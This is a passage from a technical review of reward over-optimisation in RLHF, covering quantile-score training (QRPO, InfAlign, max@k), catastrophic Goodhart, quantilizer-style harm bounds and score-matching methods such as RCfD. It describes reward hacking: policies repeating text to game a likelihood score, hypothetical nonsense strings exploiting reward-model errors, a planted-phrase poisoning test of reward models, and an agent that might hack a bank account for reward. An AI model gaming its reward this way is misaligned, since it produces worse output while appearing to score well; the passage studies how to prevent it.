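| Before training | 18.1 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 27.2 |
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 |
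| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 |

QRPO leads with Llama, though only narrowly over SimPO. With Mistral it has practically no lead, and on the UltraFeedback data it ties with two other methods. The comparison is more convincing because the judge is separate from the reward model used in training. But it compares the best run of each method, so it measures how good the answers can become. A test of over-optimisation would have to find the KL distance at which they start to get worse, which this comparison doesn't do.

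The coding experiment used LeetCode problems and scored each program by the share of tests it passed. The Llama model passed 20.9% of tests on average before training. QRPO raised this to 32.7%, DPO to 30.2%, REBEL to 26.1% and SimPO to 22.3%. Fine-tuning on correct solutions alone lowered it to 18.8%.

Matrenok and colleagues suggest that QRPO did best because the other methods lose information by converting the scores to preferences. That can't be the whole explanation, since REBEL trains on differences between scores and still did worse than DPO, which does use preferences. QRPO's lead over DPO is also modest given the reported standard deviations, 1.0 points for QRPO and 1.4 for DPO.

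### Length bias

To look for length bias, Matrenok and colleagues measured how long each trained policy's answers were relative to reference answers to the same prompt. They plotted this relative length against the logarithm of the up-weighting factor. An upward slope means training has favoured longer answers.

DPO and SimPO both had such a slope on the Magpie-Air data with Llama. SimPO's answers were shorter on average, but the longer ones among them had still gained more probability. QRPO and REBEL showed little sign of the trend. REBEL uses raw score differences, so the quantile map cannot explain the result by itself. Both methods train on the size of ArmoRM's scores, and ArmoRM's developers had trained it to counteract length bias. DPO and SimPO received only a ranking based on those scores. Matrenok and colleagues also attribute the difference to whether a method uses the size of the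 scores or only the ranking.

With Llama on UltraFeedback, however, the length correction lowered QRPO's win rate from 65.6% to 49.8%, while raising the win rates of DPO, SimPO and REBEL. This suggests that QRPO's answers were unusually long in that setting.

### InfAlign

Balashankar and colleagues start from a different problem. Developers often generate several answers when a model is in use and return only the best one, yet ordinary training treats every answer as if the user will see it. An attacker may do the reverse, asking repeatedly and keeping the most harmful answer. InfAlign adapts training to these uses in three stages:

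1. Calibrate the scores by comparing each answer with 100 reference answers to the same prompt.
2. Transform the calibrated score with a function suited to how people will use the model.
3. Train with PPO and a KL penalty on the result.

If users will see a single answer, it is best to leave the calibrated score u unchanged, which gives the same exact optimum as QRPO. For best-of-4, the chosen transformation is exp(10u). About 63% of its rise comes in the top tenth of quantiles, so training concentrates on producing excellent answers and puts less weight on typical ones. For an attacker who keeps the worst of four answers, the chosen transformation is −exp(−10u). About 63% of its rise comes in the bottom tenth, so training concentrates on removing the worst answers.

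The choice of transformation matters less as optimisation gets stronger. Matrenok and colleagues show that, for small enough beta, all smooth, strictly increasing transformations with a finite value and a nonzero slope at u = 1 lead to the same optimum once beta is rescaled. Only the slope at u = 1 still matters, because almost all the trained policy's answers rank near the top.

Balashankar and colleagues tested InfAlign on helpfulness, harmlessness and summarisation, using versions of Google's PaLM 2. For single answers at a given KL distance, calibrated scores gave higher win rates than existing methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and matched them on summarisation. With the exponential transformations, the win rate for best-of-4 was up to 3% higher than the best existing method on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summarisation. On harmlessness, the win rate for the worst of four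 answers was up to 5% higher. Calibration took about 29% of the total training time.

These comparisons plot win rates against KL distance, so they give more direct evidence about over-optimisation than QRPO's do. The judge was a larger reward model, but it was trained on the same datasets as the reward model used in training, so the two may share errors. The judge agreed with human labels about 76% to 78% of the time.

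### A test with planted phrases

To test whether calibration reduces reliance on misleading features, Balashankar and colleagues planted one in the comparison data. They added "Sure" to the start of preferred answers in the helpfulness data, and "Sorry, I can't help you with that" in the harmlessness data. A reward model could then learn to reward the phrase regardless of the rest of the answer. In the test data they put the phrase on the worse answers, so a model that relied on it would choose wrongly.

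They report that the calibrated reward models stayed more accurate than the uncalibrated ones, but show the accuracies only in a graph. The result is also hard to attribute to calibration. Converting scores to quantiles can create ties but otherwise preserves their order, so if the planted phrase gives the worse answer a higher raw score, calibration can at best produce a tie. Any further improvement must come from estimation error or from a difference in how they trained the calibrated model.

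The experiment also tested only the reward models. It did not include training a policy on the flawed scores, so it does not show whether such a policy would start more of its answers with the planted phrase.

### Training for the best of several answers

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* studies a related objective, max@k, the average of the highest score among k answers. The motivation is that reinforcement learning often makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, while reducing the range of problems it can solve given many attempts. Training for the best of k answers favours policies that keep their answers varied.

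The paper proves that optimising max@k with a KL penalty is equivalent to ordinary training on a transformed score. With raw scores, the transformation depends on the distribution of scores under the final policy, which isn't yet known. The developer has to solve for it numerically for each prompt, using a good estimate of the whole reference distribution.

With quantile scores the problem becomes much simpler. If Q(u) is the share of the trained policy's answers at or below quantile u, the paper's formula implies that the trained density at u is

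C + Q(u)ᵏ / β.

The constant C depends only on k and beta, so a developer can calculate it once for all prompts. For k = 1, the solution is the same exponential density as in QRPO.

The effect of a larger k can again be calculated for the exact optimum. At beta = 0.1 and k = 1, the lowest-ranked answers become about 2,200 times less likely. At k = 4, their probability only falls by about half. The largest up-weighting factor hardly changes, rising from 10 to about 10.5. The KL divergence falls from 1.30 to 0.40 nats and the mean quantile from 0.90 to 0.70.

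Part of that fall occurs because the policy moves less far from the reference policy. A fairer comparison uses a beta of about 0.28 for k = 1, which also gives 0.40 nats. The k = 1 policy then has a mean quantile of 0.75, but the best of four of its answers has an average quantile of 0.93, compared with 0.95 for the policy trained with k = 4.

Balashankar and colleagues had derived a similar transformation for best-of-N, but in their version the reference policy also gets N attempts, and they find the solution by repeated approximation. KAPPO, the method in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, estimates the quantities it needs from reference answers once, before training, and can then train on one answer at a time. In experiments on maths and code, it matched a method that generates groups of answers throughout training, while using a fraction of the compute.

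Quantile scores remove an effect that the paper emphasises, the concentration of training on hard problems. With right-or-wrong scores, training for at least one success in k attempts multiplies the reward by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, where p is the trained policy's success rate on the problem. For k = 4, the multiplier is about 2.9 when p is 0.1 and 0.004 when p is 0.9. With continuous quantile scores, the reference model's scores are uniformly distributed on every prompt, so the optimal density is also the same for every prompt. Training therefore no longer favours hard prompts, though the policy still keeps more variety in its answers to each prompt.

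## Whether quantile scores stop rare extreme scores from dominating training

Quantile scores limit how much training can raise the probability of any one answer. At beta = 0.1, the limit is about ten times the answer's probability before training. Training on raw scores with a KL penalty has no comparable limit, which matters most when a reward model mistakenly gives enormous scores to a few rare answers.

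### Buying a huge score with a tiny change

Suppose the reference policy writes a certain string of nonsense once in a million answers. The reward model scores the string at one billion and everything else at about zero. Training then raises the string's frequency to one in a thousand and leaves the relative odds of all other answers alone. The KL divergence is

0.001 · log(1,000) + 0.999 · log(0.999/0.999999) ≈ 0.0059 nats.

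At beta = 0.1, the penalty is about 0.0006 points, while the average score rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000. True quality hardly changes, because 99.9% of the answers are still typical of the reference policy.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reference policy's scores have a heavy tail, then for any chosen score and any positive KL divergence, some policy has a higher average score and a smaller divergence from the reference policy. A tail is heavy if the probability of scoring above x shrinks more slowly than exp(−ax) for every positive a. Pareto and lognormal distributions have heavy tails, and the normal distribution has a light one.

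The proof generalises the example to a policy that raises the probability of scoring above a high threshold t to c/t. Answers above the threshold score more than t, so the average score rises by at least about c. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/p), where p is the reference policy's probability of scoring above t. Under a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls towards zero as t rises, but the gain remains. Under a light tail, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the average score. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the largest possible gain is √(2 · KL), so a divergence of 0.0059 nats allows a gain of at most 0.11 points.

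If true quality has a light tail, a policy very close to the reference policy can't be much better than the reference, however high its average score. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for cases where the score grows without limit but quality doesn't improve.

The exact optimum would write the string almost every time, not once in a thousand answers. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that a large KL divergence is more likely than a tiny one. But someone who read a few hundred answers from the one-in-a-thousand policy would probably see nothing wrong. A reader of their earlier blog post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, objected that training has to sample the string before it can reinforce it, and that such a score would stand out in the logs. Kwa and colleagues accepted the point and changed their description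 of detecting the problem from "impossible" to "difficult".

### What depends on independence

The results so far assume nothing about how error (the score minus true quality) relates to quality. Kwa and colleagues assume that error and quality are independent for three further results, including both of the reassuring results about quality. Two of the three concern a different kind of optimisation, which keeps only answers that score above a threshold.

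| Optimisation | Tails | Independence needed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL limit | Heavy-tailed scores | No | Unlimited average score at almost no KL divergence |
| KL limit | Light-tailed scores | No | Limited average score |
| KL penalty | Light-tailed error and quality | Yes | Average quality grows without limit as beta approaches zero |
| Rising threshold | Error with a much heavier tail than quality | Yes | Average quality returns to the reference level |
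| Rising threshold | Error with a very light tail | Yes | Average quality grows without limit |

Both results in which quality grows without limit also assume that quality has no upper bound. The exact optimum gives some intuition for the result with a KL penalty. The optimal policy multiplies an answer's probability by exp(score/beta), which is exp(quality/beta) times exp(error/beta). If error and quality are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of quality, so the error adds to the KL divergence without making the answers worse.

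Independence seems to fail in practice, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, and the obvious ways of weakening the assumption don't work. In one of their examples, quality is normally distributed and the error averages zero at every level of quality, but only answers with quality between −1 and 1 have any error. The highest scores then go mostly to these middling answers when their errors are large. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of average quality as 0, although the calculation leads to 1, but quality stops improving in either case.

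El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and gives an example of the strong form with a heavy-tailed error that depends on quality.

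### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 short texts by Llama 2 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed, as did the Pythia model's scores for random tokens. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for 30,000 random token sequences were heavy-tailed, but a chat model seldom writes such sequences.

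Sampling rarely reaches the most extreme scores, so they also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method that others had developed to break chatbots' safeguards. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama and would gain only about 0.02 points, far less per nat than in the example.

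The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. Still, these measurements make catastrophic Goodhart an unlikely explanation for the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality depend on each other, so that features earning an undeserved score also make an answer worse, a problem that limiting rare extreme scores does little to solve.

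The limit may matter more when the score comes from events in the world. According to the blog post, financial returns are heavy-tailed, and agents in physics simulations have exploited bugs to reach values thousands of times higher than normal. An agent that maximises its expected wealth might try to hack its bank account despite a tiny chance of success, because the possible balance is so large.

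### What quantile scores change

The nonsense string outscores every other answer, so its quantile score is 1, however large its raw score. At beta = 0.1, the exact optimum raises its frequency from one in a million to about one in 100,000. Raising it to one in a thousand would add 0.0005 to the average quantile score and 0.00059 to the KL penalty, so it would no longer improve the training objective.

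Quantile scores limit how far training can favour an extreme answer over other high-scoring answers, because they spread the reference policy's answers evenly between 0 and 1. An upper limit on the score would not be enough alone. Suppose one string has a raw score of a billion and a developer divides every raw score by a billion, so that the string scores 1 and everything else scores about 0. At beta = 0.1, training still multiplies the string's odds relative to the other answers by about 22,000. With quantile scores, a tenth of the reference policy's answers score above 0.9, and the string's odds relative to any of these rise by a factor of at most about 2.7.

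The limit therefore needs both the quantile scores and the KL penalty. It is about 1/β when β is small, so it grows without bound as β approaches zero. Without a penalty, the best policy writes only the top-scoring answer, which is the nonsense string under either kind of score. In one of their chat experiments, Matrenok and colleagues got the highest reward at β = 0.003, where the exact optimum can make an answer 333 times as likely. They note that research papers tend to report their best results at such low values.

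*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) changes the penalty instead of the score. It replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large up-weighting factors more heavily, and proves that limiting this divergence also limits the average score if the tail shrinks roughly like exp(−xᵃ) for some positive a. This condition covers some heavy tails but not Pareto distributions. The most extreme version of the Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the largest up-weighting factor, so limiting it gives the same kind of cap as quantile scores. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) lists guarantees for the ordinary KL penalty under heavy-tailed errors as future work.

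### Bounding before or after averaging

Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded reward can prevent catastrophic Goodhart, but they warn against applying the bound to the average score. Suppose training maximises σ(average score) minus a KL penalty, where σ is a function that never exceeds 1. If scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can very occasionally produce answers with extreme scores and raise the average enough to bring σ close to 1, with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. Better ordinary answers would then add almost nothing to the objective, and the KL penalty would discourage the changes needed to produce them. Every near-optimal policy therefore has about the same quality as the reference policy.

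Quantile training stops rare extreme scores from dominating because it converts each answer's score to a quantile, which is at most 1, before taking the average. An answer that makes up a thousandth of the output can therefore contribute at most 0.001 to the average.

When a developer combines several reward models, it also matters whether they convert the scores to quantiles before or after averaging. Suppose four models rank the nonsense string last and a fifth gives it a score of one billion. If the developer averages the raw scores and then converts the average to a quantile, the string ranks first. If they convert each score first, the string's average is about 0.2 and training makes it less likely.

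Bounding the reward is a drawback when large differences in score reflect real differences in quality. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose reward should depend on the size of its gains and losses. If that reward is bounded, a large loss and a ruinous one can receive the same score. Quantile scores likewise give the same top score to every answer that beats all the reference answers, regardless of how much better it is.

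### A bound on expected harm

The cap on up-weighting also limits harm in general. Let h(y) be the harm an answer y does, measured so that it is never negative, and let w(y) be the answer's up-weighting factor. Since the trained policy's probability for y is w(y) times the reference policy's,

expected harm under the trained policy = reference average of w(y) · h(y) ≤ w_max · expected harm under the reference policy,

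where w_max is the largest up-weighting factor. If one reference answer in 10,000 is dangerous, then at beta = 0.1 at most about one trained answer in 1,000 is dangerous. This holds whatever the distribution of scores and however the reward model errs. It does not assume that error and quality are independent, and it would hold even if an adversary had chosen the scores. Because w_max is the same for every prompt, the bound also applies to the average over prompts.

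A limit on the KL divergence alone gives a much weaker guarantee. At beta = 0.1, the quantile optimum has a KL divergence of 1.3 nats from the reference policy. If the reference policy produces an answer once in a million samples, the quantile optimum produces it at most once in 100,000. Another policy with the same KL divergence could produce it 12% of the time.

### Quantilizers

The same bound appears in Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper on quantilizers, an alternative to agents that maximise expected utility. A quantilizer ranks the actions in some base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, the expected harm is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and with q = 0.01 at most 100 times. Sampling uniformly from the top tenth of the reference policy's answers is a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

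Taylor also proved that quantilizers have the highest expected score of any policy that guarantees the bound. *When to use quantilization* explains that if a policy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, the bound fails in the worst case, where all the harm comes from that action. Under a cap of 1/q, the expected score is highest when the policy raises the top-ranked actions to the cap and drops the rest, as a quantilizer does. Quantile training at beta = 0.1 has about the same cap but a lower average quantile, so it is a somewhat inefficient quantilizer.

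These guarantees limit expected harm alone, without subtracting any hidden benefits. Suppose 5% of the reference policy's answers have hidden effects worth −100, another 5% have hidden effects worth +100, and the rest have none, so the average effect is zero. If the reward model ranks the harmful answers highest and the beneficial ones lowest, then at beta = 0.1 the harmful answers make up 39% of the trained policy's output and the beneficial ones almost disappear. The average effect falls to about −39. The bound on harm still holds, because expected harm has risen from 5 to 39, which is less than tenfold. The same tenfold limit fails for the average effect, because ten times the original average is still zero. *When to use quantilization* concludes that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitating the base distribution gives a guarantee.

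When hidden effects can only be harmful, one can work out how hard to optimise. Suppose true quality is the quantile score minus a hidden harm that averages k under the reference policy. For small beta, the average quantile score is about 1 − β and the expected harm is at most about k/β, so average quality is at least about

1 − β − k/β.

This guarantee is highest at β = √k. If k = 0.0001, the best β is 0.01, which guarantees an average quality of 0.98. If k = 0.01, the best β is 0.1, which guarantees 0.80. With the exact formulas, once k exceeds 1/6, any training lowers the guarantee, so it is best to leave the reference policy unchanged. In practice, developers rarely know k, especially when it comes from rare disasters.

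### Training runs that miss the optimum

The cap holds for the exact optimum, which Matrenok and colleagues say is hard to reach in practice. It applies to the probability of a whole answer, where small changes in each token's probability multiply. If training makes every token in a 500-token answer 1% more likely, the answer becomes about 145 times as likely. For the answer to become at most ten times as likely, the average increase per token has to be below 0.5%.

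QRPO never sets a training answer's target above 1/β times its original probability, even if it estimates the quantile badly, because the estimate can't exceed 1. But the targets may be impossible to meet together. With only one reference answer per prompt, about half of the reference policy's answers would get a quantile score of 1. At β = 0.1, each would have a target of ten times its original probability, so their targets would add up to about 5, when probabilities can't total more than 1. A string that never appears in the training data has no target, so its probability could rise far more than tenfold without increasing the training loss.

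Developers can at least check for violations by sampling answers from the trained policy and computing log(π/π₀), the logarithm of the up-weighting factor, from the two models' probabilities. At beta = 0.1, a value above 2.3 shows that the policy has exceeded the cap. Finding no such value is weaker evidence that the policy respects the cap, because the sample may miss rare answers that exceed it.

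### Repeated rounds and sequences of answers

The caps multiply when each round of training uses the previous round's policy as its reference. Matrenok and colleagues note that Llama 3's developers did several rounds of DPO at beta = 0.1, updating the reference model each time, and suggest that QRPO would fit easily into such a process. With quantile scores, the nonsense string would become about ten times as common in each round. Unless someone corrected the reward model in the meantime, it would make up a tenth of all answers after five rounds and about 73% after six. Keeping the original reference policy for both the quantiles and the KL penalty would preserve the cap but make the scores less informative.

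A similar problem arises when harm depends on a sequence of answers. MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires three answers, each of which the reference policy gives independently one time in a thousand. The probability of disaster is then one in a billion. If training makes each answer ten times as likely, the probability rises to one in a million, a thousandfold increase. When the harms of separate answers add up, the tenfold bound still applies to the total.

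### A reference policy that already does harm

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the idea behind quantilizers to choosing an apple at random from a large heap with a single rotten one. The choice is very likely safe, but the paper raises the question of where such a trusted distribution would come from. In RLHF, the harm the reference policy does can vary greatly from prompt to prompt. A policy that is safe on ordinary questions may often give dangerous answers to someone who asks for them.

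A developer needs many test samples to show that dangerous answers are rare. If none of 30,000 independent answers is dangerous, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000. At beta = 0.1, this supports a bound of one in 1,000 after training, but only for the kinds of prompt tested.

Common flaws get almost no protection. If a share p of the reference policy's answers has some flaw and the reward model ranks all of them at the top, their share at the exact optimum is

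(1 − exp(−p/β)) / (1 − exp(−1/β)).

At beta = 0.1, a flaw in 5% of the reference policy's answers can spread to 39% of the trained policy's answers, and a flaw in 10% can spread to 63%. If half of the reference policy's answers are too long and the reward model prefers every one of them to the shorter answers, 99.3% of the trained policy's answers will be too long, even though none of them is more than ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy.

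## Training a model to earn the scores that human answers earn

Quantile training always favours the higher-ranked of two answers, so a flaw that the reward model likes keeps spreading as optimisation gets stronger. Score matching gives the policy a point at which to stop. The main example is Reward Calibration from Demonstration (RCfD), the squared-difference method of Rita and colleagues. With y_d for the demonstration that accompanies prompt x, the reward for the policy's answer y is

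−(r(x, y) − r(x, y_d))².

PPO maximises this quantity instead of the raw score. Rita and colleagues use no KL penalty with RCfD, so the demonstrations' scores are the only explicit restraint.

Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the reward, because the reward depends only on the difference between two of those scores.

The highest possible reward is zero. The nonsense string with a raw score of one billion would receive about −10¹⁸, so training would make it rarer, whereas quantile training makes it more common. But penalties this large can disrupt training, because Rita and colleagues whiten the rewards within each batch. In a batch of 25, one such penalty would become about −4.9 and the other 24 rewards would each become about 0.2, so the model would learn almost nothing from that step about which of the 24 answers came closest to their targets.

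### What the squared penalty matches

Rita and colleagues describe RCfD as aligning the policy's distribution of scores with that of the demonstrations. They do not derive which distribution maximises their reward, but a short calculation gives it, and it differs from the demonstrations' distribution.

Suppose people could write many different demonstrations for one prompt. Let D be the score of a randomly chosen demonstration, with mean μ, and let S be the score of the policy's answer. The policy cannot see which demonstration it will face, so S and D are independent, and the average penalty splits into three parts:

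E(S − D)² = (E S − μ)² + Var(S) + Var(D).

The policy cannot affect the last part. It removes the first part by matching the average score of the demonstrations, and the second by producing answers that all get the same score. The best policy therefore always scores exactly μ, if it can.

For example, suppose demonstrations for a prompt score 2 or 6 with equal chance. An answer scoring 4 always misses by two points and gets a reward of −4. An answer scoring 2 matches the demonstration's score half the time and misses by four points the other half, so its average reward is −8, as is that of an answer scoring 6. A policy that imitated the demonstrators perfectly would therefore average −8, which is worse than a policy whose answers always score 4, even though no demonstration scores 4.

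With only one demonstration per prompt, the target for each training prompt is a single score. A policy could match all of these targets by memorising them. On new prompts, however, the best it can do is aim for the average score that demonstrations receive on similar prompts.

For future work, Rita and colleagues suggest training on prompts without demonstrations by predicting the demonstration's score from the prompt. By the same calculation, if the prediction equals the true mean μ, the average reward changes only by the constant Var(D), so the best policy stays the same. Training would also be less noisy, because the target would no longer depend on which demonstration someone happened to write.

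The target score depends on the penalty. If the demonstrations score 2, 3 and 10, penalising the squared difference trains the policy towards their mean, 5, while penalising the absolute difference trains it towards their median, 3. To preserve the spread of scores, one could sample several answers, sort their scores, and compare them in order with the sorted demonstration scores. A policy whose two answers scored 2 and 6 would then incur no penalty against demonstrations scoring 2 and 6. This method would require several demonstrations for every prompt.

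A small average penalty keeps most scores close to their targets. If the average squared difference is 1, the policy's average score is within one point of the demonstrations' average, and at most 4% of its answers miss their targets by five points or more.

RCfD does not guarantee a limit on how far the policy moves from the reference model. If only one in 10,000 of the reference model's answers scores close to the demonstration, a policy whose answers always score that close must make such answers 10,000 times as likely on average. RCfD therefore lacks the limit on expected harm that quantile training provides.

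### Matching each prompt or all prompts together

RCfD sets a target for each prompt. One could instead pool the scores from all prompts and require the histogram of the policy's scores to match that of the demonstrations' scores. The two approaches allow very different behaviour. Suppose a dataset has two equally common prompts. Demonstrations for prompt A score 2 or 6, and demonstrations for prompt B score 7 or 11. The table gives scores that would satisfy each target.

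| Target | Scores on prompt A | Scores on prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect imitation of the demonstrators | 2 or 6 | 7 or 11 |
| RCfD | 4 | 9 |
| The same target for every prompt, 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Matching the pooled histogram | 7 or 11 | 2 or 6 |
| Matching only the overall average, 6.5 | 13 | 0 |

RCfD keeps the five-point difference between the two prompts but loses the spread of scores within each. The standard deviation of the scores across both prompts falls from 3.2 for the demonstrations to 2.5 for the policy.

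Pooled matching preserves the whole spread of scores but doesn't constrain where the policy earns its high ones. In the table, the policy scores far higher than the demonstrators on A and far lower on B, yet the pooled histogram still matches exactly. If high scores are easy to get on A and hard to get on B, training will tend towards this arrangement because it requires less change to the policy.

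RCfD sets its targets prompt by prompt, but Rita and colleagues measure success by pooling scores over the whole validation set. They compute the KL divergence between the distribution of the demonstrations' scores and that of the policy's scores. The policy that swaps the two prompts' scores would have a divergence of zero, lower than that of the best possible RCfD policy. A low value therefore doesn't show that the policy has matched the demonstrations on individual prompts.

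### The Wikipedia experiment

The first experiment uses a score that is easy to exploit. Rita and colleagues used the first 64 tokens of each Wikipedia passage as the prompt and up to 320 of the tokens that followed as the demonstration. The policy was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They scored each continuation by its average log-likelihood per token under a frozen language model, rather than with a reward model trained on human comparisons. This score is high when the frozen model assigns high probability to each successive token.

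A larger language model, the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama, judged the texts. Given a human-written article followed by a generated one, it answered yes or no to whether a human had also written the second. The share of yes answers is the naturalness score. The figures below are for texts of up to 700 tokens, and the distance column gives the KL divergence from the pooled scores of human text.

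| | Average log-likelihood | Distance from human scores | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | −1.95 | – | 0.73 |
| Starting model | −2.28 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Starting model, always choosing the likeliest token | −0.26 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Starting model, tuned sampling | −1.96 | 0.04–0.06 | 0.33 |
| Maximising log-likelihood | −0.19 | 1.07 | 0.01 |
| RCfD | −1.94 | 0.04 | 0.33 |

An average log-likelihood of −0.19 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 83%, compared with 14% for human text. The policy reached this score by repeating text, which is easy to predict once it has appeared several times. Given the opening of an article about a historic stone house in Illinois, it copied the opening sentences over and over. This is a clear case of over-optimisation, and no flaw in human labelling contributed to it.

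RCfD avoided the repetition and matched the human average almost exactly, and the match held well beyond the 320 tokens allowed in training. The starting model's log-likelihood fell as its texts got longer, and fine-tuning on the Wikipedia passages barely slowed the fall. Rita and colleagues attribute this to exposure bias. In fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from human text, but when it writes it has to continue its own text, so its errors accumulate.

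However, two small changes to sampling did as well as RCfD without any training. One lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.96, which makes likely tokens slightly more likely. The other, nucleus sampling, excluded the least likely tokens, which together held about 3% of the probability at each step. Rita and colleagues acknowledge the similar results but say RCfD has the advantage of taking its setting from the demonstrations. This advantage is modest, because the alternative only requires adjusting one number after training.

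Naturalness also stayed far below the human level, at 0.33 against 0.73, even though the two distributions of log-likelihood were nearly identical.

### The film-review experiment

The second experiment resembles ordinary RLHF more closely. The policy, again the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, received the first ten tokens of a positive film review from the IMDB dataset and had to finish it. The rest of the human review served as the demonstration. The score was the raw positive-class output of DistilBERT, a small language model that others had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The same judge decided whether each review was positive (success) and whether a human had written it (naturalness).

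| | Average score | Distance from demonstrations | Success | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 2.01 | – | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Starting model | 1.10 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Fine-tuned on demonstrations | 1.58 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Maximising the score, beta = 0 | 2.96 | 1.38 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Maximising the score, beta = 0.1 | 2.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Maximising the score, beta = 0.3 | 2.01 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
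| RCfD | 1.97 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.68 |

Without a KL penalty, maximising the score raised it to almost a point above the human average, but naturalness fell from 0.68 to 0.09. The success rate did not reflect this drop, because the judge still recognised the reviews as positive. RCfD reached nearly the same success rate and left naturalness unchanged. It also did better than fine-tuning on the same demonstrations, which hardly improved the success rate.

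The comparison with a tuned KL penalty is closer. At beta = 0.3, ordinary training matched the demonstrations' scores as well as RCfD did, but the judge rated it slightly lower. At beta = 0.1, it overshot those scores by half a point and had the best ratings of any trained policy. Rita and colleagues found these values through a parameter sweep and stress that nobody could have predicted the outcomes beforehand. RCfD has no beta to tune, although they still searched over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings for every method.

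Small differences in the table, such as the gap between 0.68 and 0.74, should not carry much weight. When Rita and colleagues first asked the judge about naturalness without showing it a human example, it gave very low ratings even to the human demonstrations, so they added one. They say that the wording of the questions strongly affects the results and that the judge is mainly useful for detecting extreme cases. The fall to 0.09 is such a case.

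The close match at 0.04 is surprising given the earlier calculation. Ten tokens reveal little about how positive the rest of a review will be, so most of the variation in the demonstrations' scores must be within prompts. The exact RCfD optimum would remove that variation, and its scores would cluster tightly around 2. The reported match suggests that the trained policy did not reach this optimum, perhaps because a model that samples one token at a time cannot control its final score very precisely. If so, the method reproduced the human distribution partly because training was imperfect.

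### Stopping where quality peaks

A demonstration's score is a convenient limit for the policy's score, but it may not be the best one. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) looked for the score at which true quality peaks, which they call the proxy point, and trained the policy not to exceed it.

The researchers tested this on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, with GPT-2 as the policy. The model wrote the next line of a conversation, and they used two scores to compare it with the line a person had written. METEOR measured overlap in words, synonyms and phrasing. The other score used a classifier to check whether both lines had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. In place of human ratings, the researchers averaged several other measures of the quality and variety of the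 wording.

To find the proxy points, they trained policies on one score at a time without a KL penalty. In both cases, quality rose and then fell. Because the two scores are correlated, the best combination differed from the pair of separate peaks, so they fitted a surface to the data from all the runs and took its highest point. Targeting this point gave better results than targeting the separate peaks.

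They then compared several ways of using the proxy points:

- **ξ-PPO** stays as close as possible to the reference policy while making each average score equal its proxy point.
- **μ-PPO** does the same but only requires the averages to be at least that high.
- **All-PPO** maximises the combined scores while keeping each average at or below its proxy point.
- **PPO-SAT** penalises the squared distance between each score and its proxy point.

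PPO-SAT closely resembles RCfD, except that it uses one fixed target for all prompts. Like ordinary PPO, it requires the developer to choose each score's weight. The first three methods adjust the weights during training. In ξ-PPO, the weight on a score rises while the score's average is too low and falls while the average is too high. The weight can become negative, which pushes the score back down.

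ξ-PPO and μ-PPO gave the best quality, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. All-PPO did less well, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The comparison was reasonably fair, since ordinary PPO and PPO-SAT each had ten preliminary runs for choosing their weights, the same number that the other methods needed for finding the proxy points. When the researchers trained three times as long as planned, ξ-PPO was also more stable than ordinary PPO.

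The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. Setting them 10% too low made quality improve faster at first but level off at a lower value. Quality also suffered when they were 10% too high, because training kept pushing the scores up past the point where they were useful. Finding the right thresholds requires some access to true quality. A variant that searched for them within a single run saved a lot of computation, but it still needed quality measurements along the way. Moskovitz and colleagues add that the range of workable thresholds in this task was small, so the search may have started near a good answer.

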